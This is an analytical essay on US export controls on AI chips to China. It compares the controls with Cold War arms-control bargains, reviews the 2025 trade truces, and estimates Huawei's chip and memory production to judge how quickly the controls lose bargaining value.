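Much of the dispute is about what the United States would give up by lifting a control. Mallaby thinks it would lose a few months of its lead, a modest sacrifice for keeping dangerous models out of circulation. McGuire points to the decades in which China has scaled up one industry after another, and expects it to do the same with AI as soon as it can buy the hardware. The case for refusing to trade a control is stronger when the access China would gain is harder to take back, and McGuire distinguishes between kinds of access. If Washington sold AI chips to China and then stopped, he told Mallaby, the effect would take years to appear, whereas an American cloud provider could in principle shut off a Chinese customer at once.

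The views also imply different timetables. McGuire expects the controls to hurt China more every year, so he is content to wait and negotiate from a better position. Mallaby thinks the controls have already failed at their main task, and Triolo expects Chinese factories to relieve the shortage over time. If they are right, Washington should find out soon what Beijing would concede in exchange for easing the controls. MacCarthy, Schonander and Sheehan do not need to time a deal, but under their approach the controls could lose their bargaining value before anyone tried to use it.

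The three approaches depend on different parties. Maximum pressure requires cooperation from Dutch and Japanese companies that make some of the most important chipmaking equipment, and from governments that host data centers. A trade requires Nvidia to supply the AI chips, Chinese companies to accept them, American developers to stop publishing certain models and Congress not to interfere. Jensen Huang had been the industry's most prominent opponent of the controls, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, and his resignation from Nvidia has weakened the lobby for selling chips to China. Parallel action requires less of allies and companies, since each government would mainly manage AI developers under its own jurisdiction.

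## Withholding a product compared with building a weapon

A government that gives up a weapon program stops making something its rival fears, while a government that lifts an export control lets its rival buy something useful. Negotiators can call either one a concession, but the two concessions leave the countries in different positions, especially if the bargain later breaks down.

### What each side gains and loses

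The Nixon administration planned about a dozen sites for Safeguard. The ABM Treaty allowed two, and a 1974 protocol reduced the number to one, so the United States avoided most of the construction cost but gave up whatever protection the other sites would have offered. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty because it could then be more confident that its missiles would reach American cities. But it acquired no American radars or interceptors, and it had to accept the same limit on its own defenses.

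The INF Treaty saved less money, because the United States had already built the missiles it gave up. But the Soviet Union gave up more, destroying 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846. The treaty gave neither country a weapon it didn't already have.

Suppose Washington lets Nvidia sell a restricted AI chip to Chinese companies. Nvidia earns revenue, and the US government collects tax on it and, under the terms it has set for recent sales, a share of the proceeds. The Chinese companies get compute they can use for any purpose, including training models that worry the United States. Washington has traded part of its lead for income, whereas with Safeguard it traded part of its planned arsenal for savings and a matching Soviet limit.

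Keeping an export control also costs the government little. The government pays for licensing officers and investigators, while companies bear most of the cost as lost sales. A president who wants to cut spending can save money by canceling a missile but would save little by lifting a control. Pressure to lift it comes mainly from the companies that want to sell.

Moscow did not have to buy anything when the United States limited Safeguard. Under a chips-for-cooperation offer, Chinese companies would pay Nvidia the market price, and Beijing would also have to cooperate on AI risk. More compute would also mean more advanced Chinese models for that cooperation to cover. A promise to test every dangerous model before release is worth less to Washington if the same deal doubles the number of dangerous models.

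Some supporters of chip sales think the United States gains more from them than this account allows. Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* (late 2025) argues that sales revenue pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. It recommends keeping China reliant on American products while concentrating the restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If that is right, Washington would lose less by lifting a control on AI chips, but it would also have less to bargain with, because it would have a reason to sell without a deal and Beijing could wait for it to do so.

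### What remains if the control returns

A lifted control is easy to reimpose, but the effects of lifting it are harder to reverse. In an example with invented numbers, the United States lifts a control in return for a promise from China, and American companies ship 100 units of AI chips to China at the start of each year. After three years, the United States concludes that China has broken the promise and reimposes the control. This stops the fourth shipment, but Chinese companies keep the 300 units they already have.

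Those units will wear out eventually. If each one works for five years, the three shipments provide 1,500 unit-years of computing (300 × 5). Chinese companies have used 600 of them by the time the control returns: 100 in the first year, 200 in the second and 300 in the third. The other 900, or 60 percent, come after the deal has collapsed. If each unit worked for only four years, the share would be half. Better chips elsewhere would also make the old ones less valuable, though they would still work.

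The threat to reimpose the control would still give some leverage. If sales continued, the Chinese stock would grow to 400 units in the fourth year and 500 in the fifth. With the control back in place, it would stay at 300 for two years and then shrink by 100 a year. Beijing would therefore stop gaining capacity at once but would not lose any until the sixth year. This is the delay McGuire had in mind when he contrasted sales with cloud access, which a provider can shut off immediately. Even then, a Chinese company would keep any model it had already trained on the rented chips. Selling in small installments would limit the stock that remains, but it would also mean offering Beijing less at any one time.

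Unlike a government that regrets selling a product, one that regrets giving up a weapon has not supplied its rival with equipment. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and installed the first interceptors of a new system in Alaska two years later. Anyone who thought it was a mistake to go thirty years without a national missile defense could count the lost time, but Russia had no American equipment to keep.

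China's side of the deal adds to the imbalance. Chinese companies would have to keep testing models before release, or keep withholding the weights of dangerous ones. If the deal ended after three years, that restraint could end too, but China would still have three years' worth of chips. The United States would gain something lasting only from some kinds of cooperation, such as a shared testing method or a warning that allowed it to fix a vulnerability. The arms treaties avoided this mismatch because both sides made the same kind of concession.

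### Whether relief counts as a concession

Washington and Beijing also disagree about whether easing the controls would be a concession. Chinese officials consider the controls wrong in the first place, so they would see easing them only as correcting that wrong.

In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), the political scientist David Baldwin argued that whether an act is a reward or a punishment depends on what the recipient expected when the attempt to influence them began. A $100 bonus is not a reward for a worker who expected $200. A warning that there will be no bonus without hard work is a threat the day before the company usually pays Christmas bonuses, but not the day after.

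Baldwin's test concerns what China expects, which may differ from what it thinks it deserves. Chinese officials can sincerely regard the controls as illegitimate and still expect them to last for years. An offer to lift them would then improve on those expectations, which makes it a reward by Baldwin's definition. An innocent prisoner values release as much as a guilty one, though he may feel less bound by whatever he promised to get it. The baseline dispute therefore does not rule out a bargain, but it gives Washington reason to worry that Beijing would not keep one.

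Beijing's expectations also change as Washington loosens or tightens the controls. Once Washington had opened the H200 to licensing in January 2026, an offer to license it could no longer win much in return. Each relaxation gives Beijing some reason to expect another, and relief that Beijing expects anyway has little bargaining value. Beijing says that the November rule on overseas data centers broke an understanding between the two presidents, and a government that believes it was already promised restraint will regard withdrawing the rule as the least Washington should do.

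Arms control involved a similar dispute over the baseline. In the early 1980s Moscow argued that medium-range nuclear weapons in Europe were already roughly balanced, so the Pershing IIs upset the balance and removing them would only restore it. Moscow still eventually agreed to destroy its own missiles. It never settled the baseline with Washington, but each side had missiles that the other could count and wanted gone.

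Baldwin identified another difference between promises and threats, which bears on whether to offer relief from chip controls or threaten more of them. A government usually bears a heavier burden when its promises succeed, because it then has to deliver, and when its threats fail. If it is unsure of the response, it will therefore make smaller promises and larger threats. An offer of AI chips fits this pattern, since Washington would have to part with the chips only if China complied. A promise to cancel a weapon is less typical, because keeping the promise means giving up a capability but also saves money. That may help explain why arms negotiators could make large promises that would be reckless with AI chips.

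Baldwin also expected rewards to make the recipient more willing to cooperate on other matters, and punishments to make it less willing. This supports Triolo's worry that tighter controls will spoil talks on safety. But Baldwin presented these claims as hypotheses, drawn partly from psychology and everyday life, and had no systematic evidence about governments.

One of his examples describes a tactic that became important in 2025. Two people are in a boat, and one offers to stop tipping it if the other will row. The offer is attractive only if he is already tipping the boat, so he imposes the harm first and later presents its removal as a reward. The Biden administration imposed the October 2022 controls to limit what China could build, and it did not say what China could do to get them lifted. Some of the controls that the Trump administration imposed in 2025 look much more like this tactic.

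### What the two governments traded in 2025

Over the course of the year, both governments restricted exports and then relaxed some of the restrictions in return for relief from the other side's. The main measures were:

| Measure | Start | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese licensing of seven rare earths and magnets | April 4, 2025 | Exports recovered in June and July; broader licenses promised in the Busan deal |
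| US block on H20 sales | April 2025 | Nvidia announced on July 14 that licenses would follow |
| US restrictions on chip-design software | Letters of May 23 and 29, 2025 | Withdrawn by July 3, 2025 |
| US rule on affiliates of listed companies | September 29, 2025 | Suspended from November 10, 2025, now until January 10, 2027 |
| Wider Chinese controls on rare earths | October 9, 2025 | Suspended for a year, now until January 10, 2027 |

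China began to require licenses for the rare earths after Trump announced steep tariffs. Manufacturers need these metals for the strong magnets in motors. Exports fell so sharply that several car production lines in the United States and Europe shut down, according to S&P Global (2026). In Geneva in May, the two governments agreed to lower tariffs, and China was to ease the restrictions. American officials soon complained about the pace. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said minerals were coming out faster than before but not as fast as agreed, as Lee (2025) reported in *US seeks deal in London on China rare earth flows, Hassett says*.

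By then Washington had restricted sales to China of electronic design automation software, which engineers use to lay out and check a semiconductor's circuits. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the restrictions through letters to the suppliers. The letters to Cadence and Siemens were dated May 23. Synopsys, the third major supplier, received one on May 29 and suspended its financial guidance for the year the same day (Synopsys, 2025). The administration also restricted ethane, a gas that China's petrochemical industry buys from the United States.

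Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* calls these measures a clear effort to gain leverage over China. Washington's motive is inferred, but the restrictions on ethane make the inference a good one, since the gas is widely available elsewhere and has little to do with weapons. As talks began in London on June 9, Hassett said openly that he expected a handshake, after which the United States would ease export controls and China would release rare earths "in volume", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

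On June 27 Treasury Secretary Bessent announced a signed agreement that would make it easier for American companies to get Chinese magnets and rare earths (Fortune, 2025). The Chinese statement did not specify which minerals Beijing would release, when, or what it would receive in return (The Washington Times, 2025). The software companies' announcements show part of what Beijing received. Synopsys learned on July 2 that the Bureau had withdrawn its restrictions, which had lasted less than six weeks. By the next day Siemens had restored full access for Chinese customers, as its software chief announced in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025), and Export Compliance Daily reported that Cadence was doing the same.

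It is much less clear that the H20 was part of a trade. Asia Business Daily reported that Hassett had said in June that the offer did not extend to high-end products like the H20, but on July 14 Nvidia announced that the government would soon license it. Bessent described the change as "all part of a mosaic" in the negotiations, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025). Chinese officials denied this and called the change a unilateral American decision that China had not requested, according to Just Security.

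Both sides had reasons to tell the story as they did. Bessent had to justify the sales to critics in Washington, and a bargain was easier to defend than a favor to Nvidia. Beijing was promoting domestic chips and would not have wanted to be obliged to the United States for an American one. If Washington did intend the H20 as its part of a bargain, it gave Beijing something Beijing would not admit to wanting, and it could hardly demand anything in return afterwards.

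The autumn round began with a more conventional security measure. Exporters need a license to send controlled goods to foreign organizations on the US Entity List, but a listed company could avoid this restriction by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. On September 29 the Bureau extended the restrictions automatically to any company at least half owned by listed organizations. It said the purpose was to close this loophole, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026).

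Ten days later China announced rare earth controls that applied beyond its borders, probably partly in response to the new rule, according to Just Security. Trump threatened additional tariffs of 100 percent. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule and China suspended its October controls.

Even the way the administration announced the suspension suggests how closely it had tied export controls to trade. The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out that Bessent disclosed it in a television interview before the Bureau had published anything. The Bureau's November notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule for one year and set it to return on November 10, 2026, unless the Bureau acted again.

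This is a sensible way to make relief reversible, but it restores only the rule. As in the shipment example, subsidiaries of listed companies keep whatever they buy during the suspension. The Bureau estimated that it would receive 245 fewer license applications over the year. That count may understate the effect on trade, because an application can cover a large order and exporters who expect a refusal often don't apply.

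### What Washington obtained

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the American account of the Busan terms. China would suspend the October controls and issue general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. It would buy at least 12 million metric tons of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years. It would restrict the chemicals used to make fentanyl, suspend retaliatory tariffs and end its investigations of American semiconductor companies.

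In return, the United States would cut its fentanyl tariffs by ten percentage points, keep other tariff increases on hold, and suspend the affiliates rule along with its port fees and other measures against Chinese shipping. The list includes no commitment on AI by either country, and neither the H20 nor chip-design software appears on it.

Washington also got less on minerals than it claimed. The White House described the result as the effective elimination of China's controls, but Beijing had only suspended some of them. China imposed its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the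 German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, points out that China's general licensing requirements remain. China also still prohibits exports to American military users.

US officials have complained repeatedly that rare earth magnets arrive too slowly and in smaller quantities than they expected, most recently in a video call with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in early November, according to The Business Times. The two governments have quarrelled for a year over shipments that customs officers can weigh, and they would find it harder still to agree on whether a Chinese company had tested an AI model properly.

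The trade truce and the AI talks remained separate in 2026, although the same officials handled both. ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) describes the AI dialogue as a separate area. The truce extensions paired a US restriction with a Chinese one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the affiliates rule suspended until January 10. China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations by two months from November 10, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

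These deals left out AI because factories were short of magnets, and a promise about AI safety would not have restarted them. Exchanging one suspension for another was also easier to negotiate, because each government could restore its own restriction within days if the other cheated. The Busan truce resembles the ABM Treaty more than a chips-for-cooperation offer does, because both sides held back from something similar and both could resume.

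### Controls made to be traded

Of all the chip controls, the restrictions on chip-design software came closest to a Cold War bargaining chip. Chinese semiconductor companies needed the software. Washington could lift the restrictions on its own, and the suppliers' announcements made it public when it did. Lifting them was also easier to reverse than allowing hardware sales, because software customers continue to depend on the supplier for access, updates and support. The United States also gave up nothing it had at the start of May.

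Export controls fail one of Bresler and Gray's conditions for a bargaining chip, that the owner pays for the capability. The Bureau only had to send a letter to three companies, which bore the cost. A government can easily replace a bargaining chip that costs it so little, but the other side can make cheap ones too, as China showed in October.

Baldwin warned that a government with a habit of buying off opponents gives others a reason to oppose it. China restricted rare earths in April, obtained relief from American controls by July, and announced much broader restrictions in October. This sequence fits his warning but doesn't prove it, because the affiliates rule preceded the October restrictions, and Beijing might have retaliated against that rule even if it had gained nothing in the summer. American negotiators could also conclude from their own success with the software that restrictions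 win concessions.

The October 2022 controls have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Nobody doubts that Washington would keep them without a deal, since it has kept them for four years under two presidents, but it is doubtful that it would give them up for one. Proposals to trade chips for cooperation concern these controls, so the 2025 trades are only a partial precedent. They show that Washington will bargain with restrictions that are a few weeks old. The affiliates rule is slightly stronger evidence, because the administration suspended it even though the Bureau had given it a security rationale.

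Just Security proposes separating "foundational" controls, which protect long-term security and are not negotiable, from "transactional" ones, which the government imposes for leverage. The distinction is useful only if the government sticks to it. Hassett said in June that the H20 was not part of the bargaining, but the administration allowed its export in July. After that, Chinese negotiators had good reason to test any American claim that a control was not negotiable. Allied governments, which Washington asks to adopt similar controls, had reason to wonder whether Washington would later trade away its own.

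*Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* goes further and says that Xi left Busan knowing that security controls were for sale "if the price is right". Its evidence from the meeting is Trump's remark that Nvidia would talk to Chinese officials while Washington acted as "referee". The published terms do not include AI chips, so the paper infers a lot from one comment. But the White House endorsed H200 sales within weeks, and Just Security treats that decision as the result of the meeting. Whether or not Xi bargained for the decision, it gave him more reason to think that the controls would loosen without any promise from China on AI.

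These deals both help and hurt anyone who hopes to trade AI chips for safety. They weakened the old position that security controls are never negotiable, which had stood in the way of any bargain. But they also set a precedent for asking little in return. If the United States relaxes controls to get magnets and soybeans, Beijing can ask why it should restrict its AI companies for the same concession. A president who has told Congress that a control is vital to national security will also find that claim harder to repeat after suspending the control for a trade deal.

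The defense of the trades is that they restored supplies the United States could not do without. Some of those supplies had military uses. Magnets made with samarium, one of the restricted rare earths, go into missiles and fighter jets, according to The Washington Times. China also produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, according to US Geological Survey figures in The Straits Times. Refusing on principle to trade a security control for minerals might have left the United States less secure. Many of the restrictions on offer in London were only weeks old, Transport Topics reported in *Trump Voices Optimism as China Talks Stretch to Day Two*, and exports of rare earths recovered that summer.

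This defense is strong for the design software, because the United States got magnet shipments resumed by lifting restrictions it had only just imposed. It is weaker for the affiliates rule, because Washington left open a loophole it had identified as a security problem, and part of what it got in return was the suspension of Chinese controls that the rule had probably helped provoke. For the H20, the defense depends on a connection that Beijing denies. Defenders also have to account for the fact that China imposed the April restrictions, which caused the shortage, in response to Trump's tariffs.

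Washington tightened the controls again despite the truce, with a November rule on overseas data centers. Eight days later, China still extended its suspension of the minerals ban, but only until January 27. Trump had just helped Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive, which may have given Beijing some hope of looser rules. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. According to bdnews24's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Trump often threatens or takes punitive technology measures shortly before he meets Chinese leaders. In its first weeks, a control that Washington means to keep can therefore look much like one it means to trade, so Chinese negotiators have reason to find out which it is before they offer anything for it.

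## How fast the controls lose bargaining value

Chinese negotiators also have to decide whether to bargain or wait. Lifting a control benefits Beijing only while the control keeps a useful product scarce, and Chinese companies have been trying to end the scarcity since 2022. Their progress determines how long Washington has to make an offer and how much the offer would have to include.

### Obsolete weapons and replaceable products

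Weapons lose bargaining value too. The United States accepted limits on its Safeguard missile defense in 1972, while still building it. Congress closed the one completed site in 1976, a few months after it became fully operational, partly because new Soviet missiles carried several warheads each and could overwhelm it. If the United States had held out four more years for better terms, it would have had almost nothing to give up in return.

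Soviet engineers caused much of that loss, so a rival has worked to devalue a bargaining chip before. But the extra warheads only cost Moscow money, while Chinese AI chips bring in revenue. Chinese companies can also train models on them, and the factories get better at producing them with each batch. China would want this industry even without a deal, so a deal would give it little reason to stop building one.

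The controls also send customers to China's own chip industry. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from a domestic supplier or go without, and its complaints show the supplier what to fix. Safeguard, by contrast, gave Moscow a reason to build more warheads but did not help pay for them.

Washington has one advantage with chip controls that it didn't have with missiles. A government has to pay to keep a weapon up to date, whereas Nvidia improves its AI chips for commercial reasons. A control on Nvidia's newest chips can keep its bargaining value while Chinese chips improve, as long as Nvidia's improve faster.

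### Ways around the shortage

Huawei, the telecommunications company, is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its main product this year is the Ascend 950. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates that the Ascend 950 delivers about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The chip comes in two versions. The 950PR has slower but more plentiful memory and suits processing prompts, while the 950DT has faster memory and suits generating answers.

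Slower chips can also work together. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, while Huawei sells a system that links 384 and planned to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei cannot do this for thousands of chips, so data traveling between distant chips has to share links, which may become congested and leave chips idle while they wait. Good software can reduce congestion by keeping most traffic between nearby chips.

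In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire accepts that many reasonably good chips can add up to a lot of computing power, but notes that the total is still the chips' quality times their quantity. A larger cluster puts more of China's chips in one place but doesn't increase how many it has. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, which would fill only about 180 of the 8,192-chip systems.

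More efficient methods reduce the number of chips a task needs. According to the Korean news site OhmyNews, DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April, needs 27 percent as much computation as its predecessor to produce each token when handling a million-token text. Storing a model's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 loses some accuracy but halves the data that a chip has to fetch from memory, which makes slower Chinese memory more practical. These savings apply to running finished models and may not carry over to training.

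Efficiency gains may not lower the bargaining value of the controls. If new methods let every chip do four times as much work, that includes the chips Washington offers, and American companies can adopt the methods too. Beijing would care less about an offer if it only wanted enough compute for a fixed set of tasks, but if it wants to keep up with the United States, it needs the chips as much as before.

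Chinese companies can use Nvidia's best products by renting capacity abroad. The scale of this renting is uncertain, but the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on overseas data centers could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Epoch puts the price of a B300, one of Nvidia's current chips, at roughly $40,000. At that price, the lost revenue would equal 1.1 million to 1.55 million chips, with perhaps five to seven times the computing power of everything Huawei makes in 2026. This estimate is too high because some of the revenue comes from networking equipment, but even half as much computing power would far exceed Huawei's output.

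The rule requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in the 2022 controls, or about 2,400 A100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit treats linked data centers as one, and it can cover chips already installed if a data center later starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", as The Indian Express reported in *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

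Diversion, the illegal supply of controlled goods, is harder to measure. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. That was enough for up to 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's previous flagship chip, which uses two dies.

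The evidence that finished AI chips are being diverted is stronger than the evidence of how many. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical "fingerprints" in Chinese open-weight models, which suggest that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. But Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell chips abroad until November, so the fingerprints do not prove that anyone smuggled the chips into China.

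Renting and diversion weaken the controls, but China still depends on American technology. If Washington stops both practices, Chinese companies will need legal access more, and the controls will regain bargaining value. Washington cannot recover lost value this way if China builds a working chip industry.

### Why market share and total compute diverge

The evidence on that industry's progress seems contradictory. The market research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, according to The Korea Times. It had earlier forecast a drop from about 63 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in 2025, according to SMM's *China's AI Server Market to See Rise in Local Chip Share* (2025), so the switch to Chinese suppliers has gone faster than TrendForce expected.

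IDC, another research firm, reports a slower change. According to IDC figures published by BTW Media, Nvidia delivered about 2.2 million AI chips in China in 2025, or 55 percent of the market, and its American competitor AMD had another 4 percent. That puts the foreign share at 59 percent, compared with TrendForce's 34 percent for the same year. The firms probably count different things. TrendForce's 2025 forecast gave 42 percent to outside suppliers such as Nvidia and 40 percent to Chinese chip suppliers. The remaining 18 percent was presumably for chips that large internet companies design for themselves. Anyone tracking the trend should use only one firm's series.

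McGuire finds that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia in total computing power. In his high-output case, Huawei produces about 4 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In his median case, the figure falls from under 3 percent to 1 percent. He also expects the gap in chip quality to widen. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and he projects that they will be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

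Some of McGuire's production figures were too low. His high case assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which he said was twice its production target and four times the US government's estimate. IDC counted 812,000 that year. But in the same essay, McGuire explained how Huawei might make that many without much progress in Chinese factories, because it still had dies from Taiwan. Epoch's more recent estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, halfway between McGuire's two cases.

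Epoch compares different chips by converting each into the number of H100s with the same processing performance. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, the figure reaches only 6 percent.

Other estimates for 2026 vary mainly because they measure different things. The research firm DIGITIMES, in *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy*, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.1 million high-end accelerators, more than twice as many as in 2025. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that compares Huawei with the whole United States. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* counts only Huawei's newest chips.

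| Source | What it measures for 2026 | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, in The Korea Times | Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI server market | Nearly 80% |
| DIGITIMES | Chinese companies' share of the world market | About 13% |
| Epoch AI | Huawei's compute output relative to Nvidia's | Under 4% |
| McGuire, median case | Huawei's compute output relative to Nvidia's | Under 3% |
| Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute | Huawei's compute output relative to US output | 1–2% |
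| Perry World House | Huawei's newest chips relative to its US competitors' output | Under 1% |

Chinese companies can buy a larger share of their compute from domestic suppliers while buying less compute overall and falling further behind American companies. Suppose they buy 60 units from foreign suppliers and 40 from domestic ones in one year. The next year, a control cuts the foreign supply to 15 units, and domestic suppliers increase theirs to 60. The domestic share doubles from 40 to 80 percent, but the total falls from 100 units to 75. If American companies increase their purchases from 1,000 units to 2,000 over the same period, Chinese purchases drop from 10 percent of the American total to less than 4 percent.

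Market share is therefore a poor measure of bargaining value. A control that kept out every Nvidia chip would give Chinese suppliers the whole market, even if their customers were short of compute. Budget shares can mislead in the same way. In a Bloomberg survey cited by TrendForce, executives expected domestic products to take 46 percent of their spending on AI chips over the next 12 months, up from 30 percent. If their total spending on AI chips grew by 30 percent, they would still spend about as much on foreign chips as before.

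The ratio to Nvidia's output has a different weakness. Most of Nvidia's chips go to American companies, and nobody proposes to offer China all of them. Beijing would compare what Washington offered with the compute Chinese companies could get without a deal, which increasingly depends on Chinese factories.

### Memory and yields

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory currently limits those factories most. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory dies. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before the United States restricted their export to China in December 2024. Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

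Epoch breaks down Huawei's production in 2026 by the memory each chip uses:

- 750,000 chips with slower memory that Chinese companies can supply
- 430,000 with foreign high-bandwidth memory from the stockpile or smuggled in during 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 with other smuggled high-bandwidth memory

About a third of the chips therefore rely on foreign memory. Epoch calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its compute output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. That estimate is somewhat low because it leaves out the 750,000 chips that use slower memory. The 990,000 chips that Huawei could build with Chinese memory of either kind, counted as half an H100 each, would equal about 2 percent of Nvidia's output.

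Even the 240,000 may be optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei was shipping own-brand memory of this type without disclosing the source. Either Chinese production is larger than it appears, or Huawei is using more foreign memory than Epoch assumes. OhmyNews reports that DeepSeek has announced plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia, which would take half of the 320,000 that Epoch expects Huawei to make this year.

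Prices also point to a shortage. In September the Russian technology site CNews relayed a Reuters report that Chinese AI chip prices had risen by 20 to 50 percent in two months because memory had become so expensive. Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for the 950DT. Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000, which would give the chip the same memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At $37,000, it offers about half as much per dollar as the B300.

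Yield, the share of dies that work, is the other constraint. The chip manufacturer SMIC does not publish its yields, but Huawei's designs offer a clue. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank them to get more working dies from SMIC. If defects fall randomly on the silicon, the share of dies without any is roughly e^(−AD), where A is a die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. If D were 0.2 per square centimeter, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 26 percent of the larger dies would be free of defects, compared with 45 percent of the smaller ones. The smaller dies also make the chip less powerful.

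Chinese memory production should grow quickly. Epoch uses estimates by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will be starting 30,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese manufacturers supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which gives it an advantage of nearly 200 times in total compute. For 2028, Epoch estimates that this advantage falls to about 100 times, because Nvidia has only 11 times as much memory but gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte.

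Memory would then matter less, and processor quality would matter more. US and allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit the quality of Huawei's processors by keeping SMIC from making denser circuits. A deal that relaxed the controls on AI chips but kept those on equipment would leave Huawei's main long-term handicap in place. The chip controls could lose bargaining value faster than the equipment controls.

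### A fixed offer and a moving one

How fast the controls lose bargaining value also depends on what Washington offers. Suppose that without a deal, Chinese companies can obtain 100 units of compute in the first year, 160 in the second and 256 in the third, an increase of 60 percent a year. Washington could offer 200 units every year, or it could start at 200 and double its offer each year as American technology improved.

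| Year | Supply without a deal | Fixed offer | Increase | Doubling offer | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 200% | 200 | 200% |
| 2 | 160 | 200 | 125% | 400 | 250% |
| 3 | 256 | 200 | 78% | 800 | 313% |

The supply without a deal grows, so the fixed offer loses value. The doubling offer gains value because it grows faster than that supply. To keep the increase at 200 percent, Washington would have to raise its offer by 60 percent a year, from 200 units to 320 and then 512.

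The fixed offer would lose value even if China made no chips of its own, much as a weapon does as it ages. McGuire notes that the computing power needed to train a leading model has increased by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a training run in the third year needs almost 18 times as much compute as one in the first, so 200 units cover a much smaller share of it.

The Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip counts as one H100, the approved shipments would about equal Huawei's entire output for 2026. The requests were nearly four times that output, which suggests strong demand even if some companies asked for more than they needed.

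In 2028, the same 879,000 chips would still add about 90 percent to the output Epoch projects for Huawei using Chinese high-bandwidth memory. By 2030, in a scenario Epoch calls optimistic for China, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, and the 879,000 chips would add only 5 to 7 percent. An offer of a fixed number of chips might therefore keep most of its value for two years and then lose nearly all of it in the next two. The decline might start earlier, because the 2028 projection leaves out smuggled memory and chips with slower memory.

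An offer of 4 percent of Nvidia's annual output would instead gain value at first. It would add about 100 percent to Huawei's output in 2026 and about 400 percent in 2028, when Epoch expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents. But if Chinese production then grew twelvefold or more by 2030, the offer would lose value unless Nvidia's output grew as quickly.

The H200 has quickly lost value as an offer. McGuire expected Huawei to have no chip more powerful than the H200 until the Ascend 960 appeared at the end of 2027. Huawei now plans to release the first version of the 960 in early 2027, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian account of an October report by The Register. Huawei may miss that date or make few of the chips, but Chinese negotiators can already cite the plan.

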